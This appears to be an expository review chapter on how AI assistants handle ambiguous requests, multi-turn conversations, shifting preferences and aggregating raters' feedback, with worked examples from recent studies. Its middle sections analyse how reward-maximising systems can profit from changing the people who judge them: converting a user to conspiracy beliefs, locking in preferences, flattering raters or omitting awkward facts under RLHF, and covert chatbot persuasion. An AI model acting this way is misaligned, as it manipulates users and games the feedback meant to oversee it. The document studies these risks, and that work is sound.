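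| | Act now | Ask first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking is final | 7.0 | 9.0 | Ask |
| Correction costs 2 | 9.4 | 9.0 | Act |
| Correction costs 5 | 8.5 | 9.0 | Ask |

In this example, asking is better when the chance of a mistake times the effort of correcting it exceeds the effort of asking. With two possible Fridays, guessing the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so asking can be better only if correcting a mistake takes more than twice as much effort as asking.

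Many earlier methods choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. Suppose the assistant also has no idea whether the dinner is for a birthday. Asking about that would remove one bit of uncertainty, compared with 0.88 bits for the question about the date, but the answer wouldn't change the booking. A method that maximises information would ask about the birthday first, while one that uses the value of information wouldn't ask about it.

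Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method, REVOIR, with simulated users. One task was to answer ambiguous questions. When the first answer was final, uncertainty-based methods using GPT-5.4-mini were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. When users could correct the answer, REVOIR was the most accurate. In a comparison using a smaller model, it was also the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell when corrections were possible.

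The researchers also let ordinary reasoning models decide when to ask clarifying questions. More reasoning effort improved accuracy only to a limited and uneven extent, and GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked at any effort setting above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to improve their answer under their existing interpretation of the question, rather than to check whether that interpretation is right.

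The other task was cooking in a simulated household for someone with hidden preferences, such as having drinks served first. The score was the share of those preferences that the result satisfied.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| REVOIR, with examples of other users | 56–59% |
| REVOIR, without examples | 49.5–51.5% |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask questions | 44% |

With examples, REVOIR asked roughly a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned policy. It also scored about 6 points higher than an assistant that always asked, so more questions did not guarantee a better meal. The method still missed more than two preferences in five. It looks only one question ahead, and in this task it asked all its questions before it started to cook, when it could not yet tell which ones would matter. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested correctable actions only on question answering, where a correction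 takes one sentence and is easier than correcting a cooked omelette.

### Do current models ask?

A test from November 2026 suggests that models often fail to ask for information even when they can't succeed without it. For *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) simulated 35 services such as email, calendars and payment systems. In one task, a user wants the assistant to reply to her husband's email and suggest a different time for dinner. Her preferred time isn't in any of her accounts, so the assistant has to ask her. The simulated user gives such details only when the assistant asks or gets them wrong.

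Across 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, 29.5% of attempts at tasks that required user input ended without the assistant consulting the user for the information it needed. The software around the model also mattered. With one popular personal-assistant program, Fable 5 completed more of the tasks that needed no user input but fewer of those that did, and it more often finished without hearing from the user. Yang and colleagues chose tasks that a strong model had already failed without help, and they designed the ones requiring user input so that consulting the user would be the hard part. The failure rate on everyday requests is probably lower.

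### When a request arrives in pieces

A user may also give the assistant everything it needs, but over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models perform when this happens. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests, in six kinds of task from programming to summarising documents, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get 60. The answer is 5 hours, because he gains only 12 an hour. If the melting is revealed last, a model may already have answered "3 hours".

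All 15 models did worse when the instructions came in pieces, by 39% on average. When Laban and colleagues put the same pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss. The researchers also ran every instruction ten times, which let them separate how good a model could be from how much it varied. Performance in the best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, and on average the best and worst runs of the same instruction were 50 points apart. In a smaller test of two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

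Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose full solutions too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Restating all the pieces at the end raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, still well below the 93% it reached with complete instructions. Repeating the earlier pieces at every turn raised the score only to 65%. This second method is more realistic, because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last.

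The size of the loss depends heavily on the task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) split questions across several messages to test systems that search a collection of documents before answering. The average loss was 11.7% when the system searched with everything the user had said, and 16.3% when it used only her latest message. A message such as "it was directed by that person" is a poor search query because it doesn't name anyone. Some of the loss in these systems therefore happens before the language model gets any evidence.

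### The dispute over the cause

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops but explain it differently. They consider an early guess reasonable for models that developers have trained to be helpful. The trouble comes with the next message, because the simulated user adds another piece without objecting to the guess, and the model takes this as approval. Liu and colleagues express the distinction as

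$$P(\text{response} \mid \text{conversation}) = \sum_{I} P(\text{response} \mid I)\; P(I \mid \text{conversation})$$

where $I$ is a possible intent. A model that solves 95% of clearly stated problems, but works out which problem the user means only 60% of the time, will succeed about 57% of the time. In their view, models do badly in conversation because the second factor falls, while their ability to solve problems stays the same.

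To test this, they placed a second language model, a mediator, between the user and the assistant. It rewrote the conversation as one complete request, using a few guidelines it had drawn from earlier failures. One guideline was that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it. On four tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% with complete instructions and 48.5% when the instructions came in pieces. The mediator raised that second score to 72.6%. Two other models also recovered about 20 points. A tool that only stored and retrieved facts from the conversation helped far less, raising GPT-4o-mini from 53.6% to 56.5%, so forgetting is not the main problem.

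Liu and colleagues also claim that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, because users leave out information that the model cannot recover. Their own experiment is evidence against this. By the last turn, the simulated user has supplied every piece of information, and the mediator reads the same conversation as the assistant. If the mediator can reconstruct the request, the conversation must contain the necessary information. *Found in Conversation* (2026) provides more direct evidence against the claim. Its training method recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance on mathematics problems and carried over to other kinds of task with little adaptation, although the smallest model became worse at single-turn problems. The claim is more plausible for details that a user never mentions, because the assistant then has to ask or know her habits.

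The models' own earlier replies explain part of the loss. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed 2,973 conversations with the user's messages unchanged and each earlier assistant reply replaced by "Acknowledged." The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, while the loss from splitting up instructions was between 0.137 and 0.224 for the five models they tested. Deleting earlier replies is a poor general remedy because scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling software tools but fell by 0.133 on programming, where earlier drafts are often useful. On tasks with a single right answer, the change turned half of the failures into successes but also turned 15% of the successes into failures.

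Newer models still lose performance when a task is spread over several messages, though not on every task. In the test by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures by task. The table shows accuracy with the whole task in one message, then with the task spread over several.

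| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% → 93% | 95% → 77% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% → 88% | 95% → 65% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% → 99% | 97% → 73% | 99% → 42% | 98% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 95% | 98% → 56% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in conversational programming may explain the first column. If so, the loss comes more from what developers have trained models to do than from a basic limit of language models. Five of the eight models in the main comparison scored 42% or 43% on the database queries. The test itself doesn't cap scores at that level, since further training raised one of the five, a version of Gemma 4, to 64%.

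### Corrections that don't take hold

In the booking example, a correction was assumed to put everything right. Chen and colleagues tested this with small changes to the request. In one problem, a user buying four bags suggests buying two instead, then either accepts or rejects the change. Averaged over all eight models and four kinds of task, accuracy was 55.4% without this exchange, 49.9% when the user accepted the change and 47.4% when she rejected it. Accuracy fell by 8 points after a rejection even though the task was the same as before. Even two messages that only discussed the original number lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

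The wrong answers often contained material that no longer applied, and 60% of the new errors after a rejected change contained the rejected proposal. In four models that the researchers tested in longer dialogues, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by about 21 points, while four neutral exchanges lowered it by 8. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also found substantial losses across model families when users revised or redirected their requests partway through.

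This affects the choice between asking and acting. If a correction loses 2 points and works only 80% of the time, booking this Friday immediately is worth 7 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 10 − 2) = 8.8. Asking is worth 9, so it is again the better choice, provided the assistant uses the answer properly. To decide whether to ask, an assistant therefore needs a realistic estimate of how well it handles corrections, as well as a model of the user.

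Training can help here too. Chen and colleagues trained each of four open models on full dialogues to match a copy of itself that saw only the final version of the request. The models' average accuracy rose from 40% to 51%.

### When one round is enough

All these difficulties would disappear if the user's first move settled what she wanted. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove that it does in some assistance games, even if the game lasts many steps.

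In one example, a person and a robot build a shape out of blocks. They start with two blocks, one on top of the other. The person adds a block, then the robot adds one. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

Suppose the robot starts with a 25% probability that the person wants the wide shape, and assumes that she acts as if she were building alone. Someone who wants the wide shape always puts her block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape does so half the time, because the order doesn't matter to her. A block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape to only 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375) = 40%, so the robot puts its own block on top. If she puts hers on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape. She therefore can't get the wide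 shape whatever she does. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below 1/3, however rational it believes her to be.

A pragmatic robot considers what else she could have done. If she had wanted the tall shape, putting a block on top would have made the first robot certain of it and made a slip less likely. Because she put the block at the side instead, the pragmatic robot becomes certain that she wants the wide shape and puts its own block at the side too.

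Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning solves the whole game under these conditions:

- Every goal has its own best first actions, none of which is also best for another goal.
- Signalling costs nothing: the pair can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
- The person is almost perfectly rational. The better first action may be better by only a tiny margin, and she has to choose it reliably anyway.

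When the conditions hold, finding the solution takes no more work than planning for a robot that already knows the goal, because the uncertainty that usually makes assistance games intractable is gone after one step. This is an advantage of simple models.

We can use the same example to work out what the robot loses if the person isn't signalling. The table gives the average points when 25% of people want the wide shape.

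| | Robot expects no signal | Robot expects a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts as if alone | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Person signals | 1.50 | 2.00 |

The worst combination is the one Milli and Dragan's ranking predicts, but the pragmatic robot still does better overall if more than a third of people signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add that the pragmatic robot gives people more control whether or not its model of them is accurate, because anyone who learns the convention can get either shape. They are right, but only people who have learned the convention get that control.

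They do not estimate how often real tasks meet their conditions. The paperclip maker already does not meet the second one, because she gives up a little to inform the robot. The first condition requires at least as many different actions as goals. This is hard to meet with blocks but much easier with language, where someone who wants a table on Friday the 12th can say so in a few extra words. Many models score 90% when instructions are complete, so a single message can work well if it contains everything needed.

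Laban and colleagues cite earlier research on public chat logs, which found that incomplete requests were common and that minor and severe omissions were about equally frequent. The user who writes "Friday" may not notice that the word is ambiguous, in which case she has no reason to choose the clearer message available to her. With longer tasks, writing out every requirement takes effort, and she may not know some of them until she sees a first attempt. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open the case in which one action suits several goals, and so narrows down the possible goals without identifying which one the user has.

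A good question can sometimes create the conditions that the first message lacked. If the assistant asks "This Friday or next?", each intent has its own short answer, which the user can give with almost no effort. The one-round result could then apply from her reply onwards, but the assistant first has to notice that "Friday" was ambiguous.

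## Preferences that change, and that the assistant can change

The user who wrote "Friday" meant one particular Friday, even if the assistant had to ask which. Over months of use, an assistant can't assume that what a user wants will stay fixed. Someone who ordered the spiciest dish on the menu in March may ask for mild food in September, and the assistant can't tell why from her message alone.

### Four explanations for one changed order

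She may have discovered that she never enjoyed very spicy food, in which case her preference stayed the same and she learned what it was. Her preference may instead have drifted for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as a stomach complaint. She may have no settled view about spice and form one whenever somebody asks, so that her answer depends partly on the question. Finally, the assistant may have influenced her. If it kept choosing restaurants with mild food because they deliver on time, she may have got used to mild food.

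In a bandit with changing rewards, the value of each arm can vary between rounds, but the agent's choices don't cause the variation. This model can therefore represent preferences that change independently of the assistant, but not changes that the assistant causes.

| Explanation | What changed | Can a bandit with changing rewards represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | What she knows about a fixed preference | It doesn't need to: the rewards are constant and only her reports change |
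| Drift | The preference, whatever the assistant does | Yes |
| Construction | Her answer, depending on how someone asks | Only if the effect ends with the answer |
| Influence | The preference, because of what the assistant did | No |

When the wording of a question helps construct the user's preference, a contextual bandit can treat that wording as part of the context. But if the user remembers saying that she likes mild food and sticks to it, the question has changed later rewards, which makes this a case of influence. Mathematicians study bandits whose arms change when the agent pulls them, but those problems carry a state from round to round and so belong with Markov decision processes. The guarantees that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved for shifting preferences don't cover influence either, since they can fail once preferences respond to the agent's choices.

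### A decision process with a changing judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the MDP to cover influence. Their *dynamic-reward MDP* is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle \quad\text{with}\quad T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

As before, $S$ is the set of states of the world and $A$ the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in. A cognitive state includes everything about her that affects how she rates an outcome, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule $T$ gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, so an action can change either.

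Each reward function rates every action, including actions the system takes while the person is in a different cognitive state. This matches how people think, since someone sober can have firm views about what her friends should let her do when she is drunk.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer or keeps him one, while doing nothing lets him return to his original self.

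| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's rating | −100 | 10 |
| Believer Bob's rating | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises *real-time reward*, in which Bob rates each action according to the cognitive state he is in when the system takes it:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1})$$

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning roughly score each video by the user's preferences at the time, because they count each click as it happens. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then rates each later one at 100. Over $H$ linked steps, converting him earns a total reward of −100 + 100($H$ − 1), and leaving him alone earns 10$H$.

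| Horizon | Convert Bob | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From three steps onwards, the best plan is to turn Bob into someone he didn't want to be.

The *initial reward* objective judges every step by $R_{\theta_0}$, the reward function Bob had at the start. This protects Bob if he is not yet a believer when the system first meets him. But if he already is one, the system's best plan is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him back if he begins to doubt them by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not free him, because a believer will keep asking for conspiracy theories.

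Optimizing for initial reward can also push people away from the preferences they started with. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but once he lives as one he hates it. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and remain one, even though by then he rates every step at −10.

### Whose rating counts?

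Carroll and colleagues call a dynamic-reward MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because one version of him wants the system never to show conspiracy theories and the other wants it always to show them. Any objective for the system has to favour some of his ratings over others. Choosing between different people's preferences raises a similar problem, but here the system's actions also determine which version of Bob gives the ratings.

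The paper gives another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100, but the nudge energises her, and she then rates nudges at 100. Many people who would forbid the recommender to convert Bob would allow the trainer to nudge Diana, yet any rule based only on rewards and transition probabilities has to treat the two cases alike.

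The state of an MDP can contain anything, so we could put $\theta$ into it and return to a single reward function. Someone would still have to write down the reward for showing a conspiracy video to original Bob, and if it is his rating at that moment, the objective is real-time reward again. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once someone has chosen how to score whole histories, it is always possible to build an ordinary MDP with the same best policies, by recording the history in the state and giving the entire reward at the end. Ordinary MDPs can therefore express any such scoring, but they don't provide a reason to prefer one way of scoring histories over another.

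To prevent his conversion, Bob would have to rate it below −800 with a horizon of ten and below −8,900 with a horizon of 100. A defender of real-time reward might say the example is unfair because Bob should rate conversion lower than −100 if it is so terrible for him. But his rating would then depend on how long he expects the system to keep running. Believer Bob could also respond by raising his own ratings, which the paper compares to strategic voting that never settles.

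If the ratings are inferred from comparisons, as in RLHF, there is a further difficulty, because comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards. Subtracting 95 from both of believer Bob's ratings, so that they become 5 and −195, would not change his choices. But converting Bob would then earn −100 + 5($H$ − 1), which is less than 10$H$ at every horizon. Whether real-time reward favours the conversion therefore depends on the constant added to believer Bob's ratings, which cannot be learned from either Bob's comparisons.

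### How far ahead the system looks

A system that maximizes real-time reward doesn't influence Bob when its horizon is one or two, so keeping systems short-sighted might seem to prevent influence. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. It also gives the system time to make up the reward it loses while influencing someone. Carroll and colleagues prove a result about this for problems with two reward functions, predictable transitions and no way back to the first reward function. If the person's long-run average rating after the change is higher than the best average without it, then every optimal plan changes her when the horizon is long enough. This is because the gain from changing her grows with every step, while the reward lost in doing so stays fixed.

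But a system with a short horizon can miss the damage its influence does. Suppose a reader gets 2 points from a proper article and 3 from clickbait, but clickbait leaves her so disillusioned that the next day's article is worth only 1. A system that maximizes one day's points sends clickbait, while one that maximizes the total over two days sends a proper article first and clickbait second, because 2 + 3 is more than 3 + 1. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

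Training can reward a system for changing the person who judges it, even with a horizon of one. In single-turn RLHF, raters score an answer after they have read it. The paper likens this to *final reward*, under which everything is evaluated from the cognitive state the person ends up in. Under final reward, converting Bob is best even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob rates it at 100, while an unconverted Bob would have rated inaction at only 10. A chatbot can similarly gain from flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or omitting awkward facts, if this makes the rater think better of the answer. A contextual bandit has no variable for a change in the rater, but a model trained as if it faced a contextual bandit can still get more reward by causing such a change.

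### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives a designer might choose. The table applies them to Bob, who starts as his original self, and to Derek, who starts out wanting to be a poet.

| Objective | Whose rating counts | Converts Bob? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes, from three steps | No |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes |
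| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the system | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but preferences must follow their natural course | No | No |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
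| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | No | No |

*ParetoUD* is the paper's own cautious proposal. It accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. Original Bob rates each conspiracy video 110 points below inaction, so ParetoUD rejects any policy that shows even one.

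Two of the objectives protect both men by having the system do nothing. Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so they also forbid her trainer from ever nudging her. The paper concludes that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

These are toy examples. A single counterexample is enough to show that an objective is unsafe in general, but not how often it would fail in practice. The analysis also assumes that the system knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how they change, and that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, which is doubtful when someone has just asked a chatbot a question. The reward functions also can't directly rate the change itself, so Bob has no way to say that he could put up with the videos but would hate to become a believer.

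Still, the paper expresses cautious optimism. People manage to help friends whose wishes change, in ways those friends find acceptable, without a theory of whose wishes count.

### How often preferences move, and whether models notice

Measuring drift requires following the same people over time. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about 52 everyday preferences, from food and daily rhythms to risk and planning. Participants also named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and picked six preferences it could change. They rated these six immediately and again in the next survey.

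Of the 470 planned events that happened or were under way, 17.5% were followed by a change of at least three points on a seven-point scale in two to five of the six preference ratings. The researchers chose this definition to match a simulator they were building, so it excludes events after which only one preference or all six moved that much. Participants had picked preferences they thought the event might affect, which probably raises the figure. But the figure covers only planned events, and unplanned ones such as a bereavement or a redundancy might change preferences more. It also combines drift with learning, since someone who likes pottery less after her first class may only have found out what it involves.

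The simulator used these results to generate six months of conversations for each of 360 imaginary users. One of them enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but never says that her preference has changed. Later, a model has to choose the best of five replies to her, one of which suits her old preference.

The best of the 25 models in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered incorrectly without seeing the conversations.

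When a preference had changed, an average of 29.2% of the models' errors matched the outdated preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. All 25 models were above 25%, but the effect was small, and accuracy was on average only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in working out what the user preferred at all.

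Li and colleagues also tested two newer models on 200 of the questions.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 63.5% | 28.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 58.0% | 27.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 69.0% | 49.0% |

Removing everything irrelevant from the history didn't help, so the models were failing to infer the new preference from the event, not losing track of the evidence in a long history. Search didn't solve this either. When the researchers kept only the ten turns that best matched the question, Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52% to 42%. A message about a new job doesn't resemble a question about conversational style, so a search based on similarity tends to miss it.

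People can usually infer the new preference from a life event. When the researchers showed three annotators the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority chose the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions. But the annotators were choosing from a list of five values, and the designers had decided which events changed which preferences. In the human survey, fewer than one event in five produced the kind of shift the researchers were counting, so an assistant that assumed every new chief executive no longer wanted Socratic questions would often be wrong. A life event may be more useful as a reason to ask the user whether a preference has changed, since a single sentence from the user helped both models so much.

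### Influence in use

The survey did not test whether assistants change preferences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in a 28-day trial with OpenAI, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They analysed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned some to discuss personal topics and some to discuss non-personal ones, and let the rest talk about anything. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human.

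| Conversations | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Across all three groups, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Random assignment provides good evidence that personal conversations caused a larger shift than non-personal ones, even after adjusting for the groups' different starting points. The trial can't show what would have happened without AI, because everyone used it. It also measured what people said they would choose, which may differ from what they would do. More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled are missing from the analysis, mostly because they skipped tasks or surveys.

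Carroll and colleagues count any departure from how a person's preferences would have developed without the system as influence, whether or not anyone intended it. The trial therefore looks like a case of influence, but part of the change may be learning. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to describe an emotional experience to either an AI or a stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The first group also rated AI as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Someone who has always wanted the most supportive listener available may choose a chatbot after discovering that it listens better than she thought, without any change in what she wants. But she can't learn from a five-minute conversation what years of confiding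 in chatbots would do to her friendships.

Covert persuasion had much less effect in an experiment with 3,160 people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and let participants get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. At the end, other participants had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

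Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. For support for a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The difference arose partly because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But low exposure explains only part of the gap. After a correction for it, the estimated effect on those who heard the arguments was still only 0.068. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income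 in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The two trials are compatible. In the 28-day trial, the personal group confided in an AI every day and then said whether they wanted to keep doing so. In the second trial, basic income came up only occasionally, in conversations about other things. The small effect there is reassuring about hidden political instructions this restrained, though Velez and colleagues point out that a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. The effect is weaker evidence about habits that involve the assistant itself.

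Nor did anyone train the covert chatbot to profit from the opinions it changed, which is the danger in Bob's example. The result does cast doubt on another part of that example, in which one video is certain to convert him. Suppose instead that each attempt works with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves him as he was. An attempt costs 110 points compared with doing nothing, and if it succeeds it gains 90 points on every remaining step. Under real-time reward, trying is worthwhile when

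$$90\,p\,(H-1) > 110$$

That happens from a horizon of three steps if success is certain, and from a horizon of 124 steps if the chance of success is 1%. People who are hard to persuade are therefore much safer from a system that plans a few steps ahead than from one that plans over years of daily use.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

All these studies treat a person's answer as a measurement of a preference she already had. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decades of psychology to argue that asking often helps to create the preference. For example, people like a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its death rate, even if the probabilities are the same. They can express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After making a choice, they tend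 to value the chosen option more, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand.

If this is right, asking "This Friday or next?" probably reveals what the user wants, while asking "Would you prefer a secure career or an interesting one?" may partly determine it. Asking a rater to compare two chatbot answers may also partly determine her preference if she had never thought about which was better.

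Kanwal and Tran also describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal commitments to broad values. A smoker can want a cigarette and want to be someone who doesn't smoke. Their model keeps a person's preferences $\theta$ separate from her beliefs $b$, and an action $a$ separate from the way the system presents it, $m$. With $x$ for the state of the world,

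$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

The mathematics can now represent preference construction, because the wording of a question can affect later preferences. It also separates learning, which changes $b$, from a change in $\theta$. But the system cannot observe either directly, so it would still have to infer which change had affected the people in the 28-day trial.

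Because every system people use shapes what they want, Kanwal and Tran think designers should govern influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They criticise ParetoUD because inaction always passes its test, so it would often recommend inaction in real situations. They would instead limit how a system may change someone. One limit is that her layers of preference should not end up in lasting conflict. Another is that she should endorse how things went, judging by the preferences she ends up with.

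But to call any change bad, we need some standard that doesn't change along with the preference. Bob ends up a believer who endorses everything that happened to him, so his conversion passes the test of endorsement for the same reason that it scores well under final reward. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on the distortion of beliefs, which might well rule out his conversion. But they would rule it out because the theories are false or the methods underhand, and that doesn't depend on what Bob comes to think. The paper's own formulas also contain a fixed standard, since the system is supposed to estimate and improve the person's "true experienced well-being" over the whole course of events. If there is such a quantity, her changing preferences are partly evidence about something stable, as they are in the simpler models. If there isn't, it is unclear what the system is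 estimating.

The standard may not need to be a complete reward function. Together, a rule against deception and a rule that people must be able to go back would prohibit both Bob's conversion and the lock-in, without specifying how much he should value anything. Diana could authorise her trainer in advance, while she has the energy to want it.

Rules like these don't settle every case. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Nobody has deceived her, and she can change her mind again tomorrow, but the assistant still has to decide which instruction to follow.

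## Several people with different preferences

When developers train a chatbot on comparisons from many raters, they usually fit one reward function to all the comparisons, even if the raters want different things. This function may describe preferences that nobody holds.

### One reward function for two groups

Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 5. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. To match that rate, a Bradley–Terry model has to give A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. Training then favours A, even though A is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 on average and B is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, because the comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to the other.

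People's slips supply some of the missing information. If everyone is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, members of the first group pick A only 73% of the time, because the difference matters little to them, while members of the second pick B more than 99% of the time. A wins only 44% of comparisons, so the reward model favours B. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.6, the first group slips rarely enough that A wins most comparisons, and the reward model favours A again.

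The average of 2.0 also depends on a point meaning the same to both groups. Their choices can't confirm this, because someone who values B at 5 and has $\beta = 1$ behaves exactly like someone who values it at 1 and has $\beta = 5$. If we put everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.4, so A becomes the better answer. Designers have to decide whether the second group cares more or just chooses more carefully, or find out from evidence other than their choices.

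### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes who the rater is, which instructions she was following and what mistakes she made. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a little time but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college.

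Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is also the name of an old voting rule. Apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect the order, the Borda count of an answer is its average chance of beating each of the other $m - 1$ answers:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

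Suppose there is a third answer, C. The first group (60%) ranks the answers A, B, C, and the second (40%) ranks them B, C, A.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
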